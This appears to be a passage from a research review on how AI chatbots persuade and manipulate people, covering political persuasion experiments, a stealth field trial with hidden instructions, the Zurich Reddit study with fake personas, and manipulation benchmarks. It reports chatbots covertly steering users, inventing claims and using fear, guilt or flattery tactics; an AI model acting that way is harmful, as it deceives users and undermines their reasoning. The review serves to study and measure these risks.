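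This experiment changed speed and length together, which reduced the number of claims. On its own, it can't show that the claims caused the persuasion, rather than fuller explanations or a livelier exchange. Statistical evidence gives a little support to the role of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people's opinions, and it was more strongly related to persuasion than the number of words. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and chatbots. The earlier *Levers of Political Persuasion* found a similar pattern across prompts, where each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. These are correlations, and a chatbot that makes more claims may also differ in other ways.

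Even if claims do matter, it is unclear how they persuade people. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

A popular rival explanation is personal targeting, where a chatbot chooses arguments to suit what it knows about someone. Earlier work gave this some support. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. But people can find a message persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings are weak evidence that targeting changes minds. Studies that measured opinions directly found little benefit. *The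 Levers of Political Persuasion* tested chatbots that were given people's initial views and their reasons for them, including some versions also trained on age, gender and party. None of these methods moved opinions by more than one additional point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A profile may add so little because chatbots can respond to what a person writes without one.

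Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for conversations over static messages. The UK study did find one, and it deserves more weight on this point because it was much larger.

Rapport is another possible explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the chatbots down, people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7, and people found the slower chatbots more humanlike. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison was not randomized. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* assigned approaches at random, and chatbots that used moral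 reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's values) or deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal experiences) did worse than chatbots with only the basic prompt. People may respond better to these techniques when another person uses them.

A 2026 version of the quiz study linked the model's success to how much conviction its wording expressed. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but their chatbots used fewer emphatic words than the humans they outperformed.

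Chen and colleagues reused the UK study's fact-and-evidence prompt and found that it cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Claude, Gemini and Grok were slightly more persuasive with the prompt, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Asking for facts evidently does not reliably make every model more persuasive. This result is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the information account, but it would contradict the account itself only if GPT-4.1 made more claims under the prompt and still persuaded fewer people.

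### Persuasion and accuracy

Someone who is given 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has no time to check them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* used a language model with web access to check 466,769 claims. The model rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. However, accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. Under the fact-and-evidence prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers estimate that 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination of conditions, compared with 16% in the average condition.

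False claims don't seem to be what makes these chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-and-evidence prompt. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims plausibly appear because a model prompted to keep producing evidence runs short of good evidence.

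False claims don't seem to reduce persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A developer who trains a chatbot only on how far it moves people's opinions would therefore get no signal that it was misleading them.

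The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't always hold. Imitating successful dialogues made the Llama models almost five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive, and some of the newer chatbots in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues showed that instructing a chatbot to be truthful doesn't ensure accuracy. Vargiu and Nai, who wrote the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warned in remarks quoted by Nature Asia that gaps in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even under such an instruction.

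### From opinions to actions

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act. In the two petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The prompt to use facts and evidence was among the best at increasing support for the petition's cause, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the chatbot mix all the techniques, such as making a concrete plan or imagining later regret, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

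One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mainly among those who didn't support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. A campaign would need different chatbots to win over opponents and to get its supporters to turn out. But all eight strategies worked fairly well, and their results differed so little that we can't learn much about which mechanism drives action by comparing their averages.

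Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. They worked with a canvassing firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, eighteen of the firm's canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. The chatbot was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so information may still move people to act when it describes what their action would do. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and people may be harder to persuade when more is at stake.

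### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained one month after the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

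The small effect that remained suggests that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A two-point shift could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people, but the campaign would do better to hold its conversations shortly before polling day.

### Warnings about bias

Persuasion may also weaken if people come to see chatbots as partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some people read that its training data leaned towards the other party's sources. A stronger version of this warning added a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,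 with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans or Donald Trump for Democrats.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might stop listening. The researchers found no clear difference in the warning's effect between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans.

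The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. Everyone in the study talked with ChatGPT about their mistaken belief, and people tend to give milder answers in a second survey even without a conversation. If 0.20 of the drop would have happened anyway, the conversation's true effect was 1.00 and the warning removed 0.34 of it, or 34%. Even then, about two-thirds of the effect remained. The warning reduced persuasion even though the chatbot was telling the truth, so accusations of bias can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Merely learning that a machine wrote a message seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

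## How much persuasion happens in everyday use?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. In everyday use, people choose their own topics and seldom choose politics. How much persuasion happens therefore depends on both how often people discuss politics with a chatbot and how persuasive the chatbot is in those conversations.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

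About half of US adults use chatbots, but few use them to follow an election. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of the 5,273 adults in a Pew Research Center survey were using chatbots for information about the elections in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, 76% of this group wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults.

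Other surveys give higher figures because their questions are broader. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults got news from chatbots. In October 2025, Shin found that two in ten respondents had got political information of any kind from them, often without looking for it. Only 12% of Shin's respondents trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or more, and over half almost never did. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a poll from May in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. It also predicts that many more voters will see AI-written election information in the summaries above search results, which involve no conversation.

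Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 user conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and roughly one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Both shares rose steeply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share about elections or voting at more than 5% on Election Day, about ten times the September figure.

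Smaller elections have a similar but weaker effect. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. The increase was small in absolute terms, because politics was the main subject of only about half a percent of US conversations with Claude that spring. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Users of other chatbots may behave differently.

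### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

These figures suggest that a chatbot has few chances to persuade its users, but they don't measure how persuasive it would be when it had one. The best evidence on that is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, published in November 2026.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used another chatbot were asked to bring a summary of their preferences, so that they would not have to start over. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They wanted participants to become familiar with the chatbot, because people may be more easily persuaded by one they know than by one they first use in a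 survey. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August, the researchers randomly assigned 1,422 of the 3,160 participants to the stealth chatbot, which argued against their view of universal basic income, and 1,106 to the control group. The remaining 632 also used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one overt conversation about basic income during the final survey.

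Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views about it, and politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the chatbot to explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to mention the policy. A second AI model checked for insertions that seemed forced, and the software deleted them if they were in a reply's last paragraph.

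The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. All three groups saw these additions, which kept the comparison between them fair. Exposure reached 60% by the end of the study, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. With the hidden instruction alone, fewer users would therefore have been exposed by then. Even with the additions, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

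Other political topics would have offered fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 SD for one overt conversation. On a yes-or-no ballot about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shift would be 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation. The stealth estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant only in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered, which looks for movement in the predicted direction alone. For the ballot question, the stealth interval runs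 from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect on votes.

### Why the effect was so small

The stealth chatbot's few openings to make its argument explain only part of why it had a smaller effect than the overt conversation. The overt conversation had roughly ten times the effect of being assigned to the stealth chatbot. Among people whom the stealth argument reached, the effect was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and something else must account for the remaining factor of five.

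The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people before the launch, one conversation on the topic moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. Velez and colleagues also hid the chatbot's instructions in their experiment about social media, which they ran during the four weeks of familiarization. The chatbot that praised social media still moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, so a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when people are paid to discuss the topic.

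| Treatment | Effect (SD) | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | Straight afterwards |
| Hidden instruction on social media, with people paid to discuss it | 0.168 | While the instruction was active |
| The same | 0.101 | Three weeks later |
| The same | 0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) | About nine weeks later |
| Hidden instruction on basic income, people it reached | 0.068 | End of eight weeks |
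| Hidden instruction on basic income, everyone assigned | 0.034 | End of eight weeks |

Much of the remaining gap most likely arose because the stealth arguments were weak. When the stealth chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People whose chatbot argued the assigned side at all had fewer than three such conversations on average, so they saw perhaps 150 words on the subject over eight weeks. Those words came in the middle of conversations about something else, and people had little reason to think them through.

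A difference between the two directions of argument supports this explanation. The stealth chatbot often conceded the benefits of basic income before expressing doubts about it, but usually argued for the policy without qualification. It moved opponents towards basic income by 0.057 SD but moved supporters away from it by only 0.022 SD. The overt conversation moved supporters further than opponents (0.42 against 0.22 SD), so the stealth chatbot's smaller effect on supporters was not because they were more stubborn. These comparisons are only suggestive because the researchers made them after seeing the data.

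Velez and colleagues also provide weak evidence that more exposure would not have increased persuasion. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. Even the estimate for the whole sample has a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

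Forgetting probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while the chatbot might have made its stealth argument weeks before the final survey. If the overt effect had faded as fast as the one in the social media experiment, it would have been about 0.22 SD after three weeks, and the stealth effect among those the argument reached would have been nearly a third of that. Consistent with this, the stealth effect was larger among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey. Among those in this group whom the argument reached, it was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. This figure is only a rough guide, because respondents' own choice of topics determined who was in the group.

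### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. They are right if people take a 21-point shift to mean that a company could move all its users that far by editing a hidden prompt. A survey experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation on the people who have one, but the effect on an electorate also depends on how many people do. A 21-point shift among 5% of voters moves the average across all voters by about one point, as does a one-point shift among all of them.

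Small shifts can therefore matter if they reach enough people. If half of voters used a chatbot that moved them by one percentage point, the result would change by half a point, enough to decide a very close referendum. But the one-point estimate is too uncertain for a confident forecast, and it comes from a topic on which opinions should be easy to move. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues. Their participants also had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, so the chatbot had more chances to influence them than it would have with many ordinary users.

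Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, did not train the model to persuade, and did not steer its web searches towards slanted sources. Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. They had also used the chatbot for only a month when the treatment began, while many people have used a commercial one for years. The experiment covered only one policy, basic income, whereas a company could slant answers about taxes, immigration and crime at once. Those small effects might add up to a change in how someone votes, but no one can infer the size of that change from this study. But a broad slant would be easier to catch, since auditors can put the same questions to a chatbot every week and look for changes in its answers.

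Companies may also hold back for fear of losing customers. People in the stealth group were 0.113 SD less willing than the control group to recommend the chatbot and 0.113 SD less inclined to keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent were not detectably lower. But the researchers were paying them to continue, so the message counts are a poor test of whether customers who are free to switch to a rival would leave.

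*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI makes political content much easier to produce but does little to make people pay attention to it. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about. The field experiment fits this prediction well, because participants rarely raised topics that gave the chatbot an opening to persuade them, even when they used it every week.

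The same paper warns, however, that governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the technology. The commercial restraint that Velez and colleagues describe would then be much weaker, because users who noticed the slant might have no other chatbot to turn to. A government could also maintain the slant for years, and an eight-week trial about one policy in the United States can't show what effect that would have.

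Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people without their knowledge or consent. Between late 2024 and early 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Some accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at least three times as often as human ones. After the forum's moderators objected, the researchers decided not to publish.

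Their results are weak evidence, even apart from the ethics. People who post on Change My View are inviting others to persuade them, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Posters award deltas publicly, as a courtesy as well as to report a changed mind, and nobody surveyed their opinions before and after. The researchers also did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and the invented life stories make it hard to tell how much of the success came from the arguments. The study does show that AI accounts could take part in a busy forum for months without most users noticing.

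Voters who ask a chatbot about obscure contests are a more worrying case than the average user. Anthropic found that most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it his political beliefs and comparing candidates. Several other voters told NPR they used chatbots for local races that get little news coverage.

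In such conversations, the user raises the topic, wants a detailed answer and may have no firm opinion to defend. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for a contest between well-known candidates, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for county judge. The stealth estimate of 0.034 SD is of little use here, because it averages over many people whose conversations never touched on the topic. The overt experiments are more similar in conversation length and user attention, although their chatbots had instructions to take a side. To find out how much a slanted answer matters here, researchers would need to randomize the answers undecided voters receive about real local contests, which would be hard to justify ethically during an election.

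## How can manipulation be told from legitimate influence?

Suppose Dana's support for free buses rose from 60 to 80 because a chatbot told her, correctly, that fares cover only 20% of the bus company's costs. Most people would call that learning. If the chatbot had instead made her feel guilty about her poorer neighbours, or invented a town where free buses halved the traffic, many would call it manipulation. A survey would record the same 20-point rise in each case, so researchers need some further test to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

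### Five tests and their hard cases

The simplest test is whether the influencer tried to deceive, that is, to create a false belief. This test covers outright fabrication, such as the invented town, but misses a chatbot that states only true facts and leaves out every fact that counts against its side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people also describe nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as manipulation, although these need not involve trickery.

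A second test is whether the influence bypasses reason. A strict reading covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (as popularly imagined) but hardly anything a chatbot does, because even a guilt trip works only if the person understands it. A loose reading, which counts any influence that isn't rational, condemns dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) takes a middle position, defining manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This still leaves awkward cases, such as how a surgeon should describe risk. Patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", and the surgeon has to mention one of the two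 figures first.

Researchers can also test for manipulation by checking whether people's beliefs moved away from the truth. This works for factual questions, such as what share of a bus system's costs fares cover, but not for whether buses should be free, which has no correct answer. The test can also miss manipulation, such as when a chatbot uses a made-up story to frighten someone into believing a true claim.

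Defining manipulation as influence with a hidden purpose would cover stealth persuasion and answers that a sponsor has secretly paid for, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone knows what the teenager wants. With AI, it may also be unclear whether anyone had a purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time may learn to manipulate people because this earns it more reward, even if its designers never intended it. The paper distinguishes the incentive to influence people from intent, which means that the system's behaviour is part of something like a plan. Researchers can look for incentives in how a company trained a system, but a system may not act on an incentive, and there was no agreed way at the time to establish intent.

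The last test is whether people endorse the change once they learn how it came about. It appeals because it leaves the verdict to the person affected. But if a chatbot has distorted someone's judgement, she will use that same judgement to assess what happened. Carroll and colleagues add that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes. People may also reject sound influence, as some did when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them that ChatGPT was biased.

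Some philosophers conclude that no definition can cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, which an influence can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can simply name the feature that troubles people and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Experimenters have mostly taken this approach, though they have studied different features.

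### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a chatbot's influence with that of a process many people consider fair, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. This avoids having to decide which opinions are right. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

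The benchmark uses four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which together covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics were US political issues, such as taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The other half were about chatbots, including whether they should be humanlike and which sources they should cite.

Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans a policy topic and one of six chatbots: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. The only hidden instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker, so these were very nearly default chatbots. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average.

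About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, although some of that is the ordinary variation between any two surveys. The main result is that average support for each proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as in the deliberative polls. Chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 2% of the time for the political questions (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so using a chatbot or answering the survey twice doesn't explain it.

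The researchers found no reliable difference between the six models in how they changed opinions, even though participants rated the models quite differently. Participants rated DeepSeek highly as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures. How much people like a chatbot may therefore be a poor indicator of how much it influences them.

After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the questions about chatbots, whereas deliberation in the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

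Deliberation and a chatbot can shift a group's average opinion by the same amount but have different effects on how far apart its members are. Suppose two people start at 4 and 6, an average of 5. If deliberation moves them to 5.5 and 6.5, the average rises to 6 and they end up closer together. If a chatbot leaves the first at 4 and moves the second to 8, the average also rises to 6, but they end up further apart.

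The increase in spread is less certain than the agreement in direction. Answers were significantly more spread out after the conversation than before it (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some of the increase may therefore have happened without any discussion of policy. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views would have, but they did not test this explanation.

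Critics can object that a chatbot may shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation but by a different process. For example, if deliberation raised support for nuclear power because people learned about its safety record, a chatbot that raised support by frightening people about blackouts would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change beliefs in very different ways from deliberation, and they advise against training models to do well on the benchmark.

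The objection is strong if the benchmark is meant to certify that a chatbot respects people's autonomy. A deliberative poll has authority because participants get a balanced briefing, hear competing experts and meet people who disagree, and a ten-minute chat with a chatbot guarantees none of these. The tentative results on spread also suggest that the two processes differ. To compare them, researchers would have to check whether the chatbots presented opposing arguments and whether people could explain those arguments afterwards.

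The benchmark is more useful as a warning system. A chatbot that consistently moved people's views in the opposite direction from deliberation would deserve investigation, especially if the change benefited the company that made it. The change might still be legitimate, because a chatbot can supply accurate information that the participants in a poll lacked. The benchmark also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much since the polls.

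### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Another approach is to build a deliberately manipulative chatbot and test how it affects people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful in different ways, such as a product that didn't exist or a cheap one with an expensive subscription.

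Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
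|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option (purchases) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option (emotional problems) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

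The paper's abstract gives the neutral rate of harmful switches for purchases as 35.8%, which would narrow the gap but leave it large. The list of strategies made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, so a company or a criminal would apparently need no expertise in psychology, only a model that will pursue the aim.

Most people rated even the manipulative chatbots as helpful before the researchers revealed the hidden aims. Among people who discussed purchases, 13% and 29% of those using the two manipulative versions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Fewer than 10% of those who discussed emotional problems did. These ratings suggest that many people didn't notice the manipulation, but they can't show whether people would have approved of it.

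The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to real decisions. Participants didn't risk losing money or a friend, and they couldn't look up reviews because the products had no names. The study also doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, because its designers decided in advance which option was best, and nobody can do that for a debate about taxes or free buses.

### How often models manipulate and how well it works

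Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a chatbot tries to undermine someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act concerns outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

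The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbot. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. A second had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that also argued for one side. To measure behaviour, the researchers offered people the chance to sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up part of a bonus.

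To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. A model can therefore use these tactics without being told to, but the 8.8% rate doesn't describe everyday use, because that chatbot also had a hidden goal.

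| Domain | Chatbots compared with cards | Manipulative instructions compared with a hidden goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed beliefs more often, and more people agreed to sign a petition | No detectable difference |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed beliefs more often, and more people staked their bonus | Strengthened beliefs more often, with no detectable difference in reversals or staked bonuses |
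| Health | The manipulative version reversed beliefs more often; the other strengthened them less often | Reversed beliefs more often |

In public policy, the version that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often was not detectably more successful. This fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that adding a list of strategies to a hidden aim made little difference. The policy result doesn't show that manipulation never works, because the extra tactics may have had an effect too small to detect, and the manipulative instructions did help in some of the finance and health comparisons.

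Comparing either chatbot with the cards is little help in detecting manipulation. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including changes that came from good arguments. In the finance study, people may have changed their minds more with a chatbot because the conversation helped them understand the investments better than the cards did.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the chatbot maligned other groups or made people doubt their environment. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not randomize individual tactics, so they can't tell these explanations apart. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the chatbot given a list of strategies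 chose flattering and pleasant ones far more often than guilt, so a search for threatening language would miss much of the manipulation.

Many tests measure only the manipulative tactics a model uses. *CogManip* (2026), for example, evaluates 13 models in conversations where GPT-4o acts as both the user and the judge. Such a test is practical to run on every new model and can reveal process harm, but it can't show whether a real person would have changed her mind. Simulated users may also distort the count of tactics, since Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of them in simulated conversations than in those with real people.

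Results from one setting also don't transfer well to another. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in one domain did not predict success in the others well.

### Unintended political slant

A default chatbot can also favour one side even if nobody intended it to. Most tests for manipulation don't fit such a slant well, since it may involve no hidden purpose or false statement, but it could still move many people in the same direction.

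The evidence that language models lean left is fairly consistent, though the size of the lean depends on the measure. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models answer the same questions as American voters, judges and members of Congress. On 46 policy questions from a voter survey, every model they placed fell on the Democratic side. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked more moderate and covered most of the range between the parties. The averages also hid strong positions on particular issues. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

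Much of the slant seems to come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after post-training. Most of the models started near the political centre, and all three families ended up close to the average strong Democrat.

Companies can change a model's slant, but not always predictably. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of two political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier testing, but the other quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Few people use a chatbot to fill in a political quiz, so these results are weak evidence about what users read.

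The two experiments that most directly test whether the slant changes users' views had conflicting results. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), registered voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbots had no instruction to persuade, but their responses favoured Biden. After five exchanges, average support for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Support rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than in a control group that wrote down political thoughts without a chatbot.

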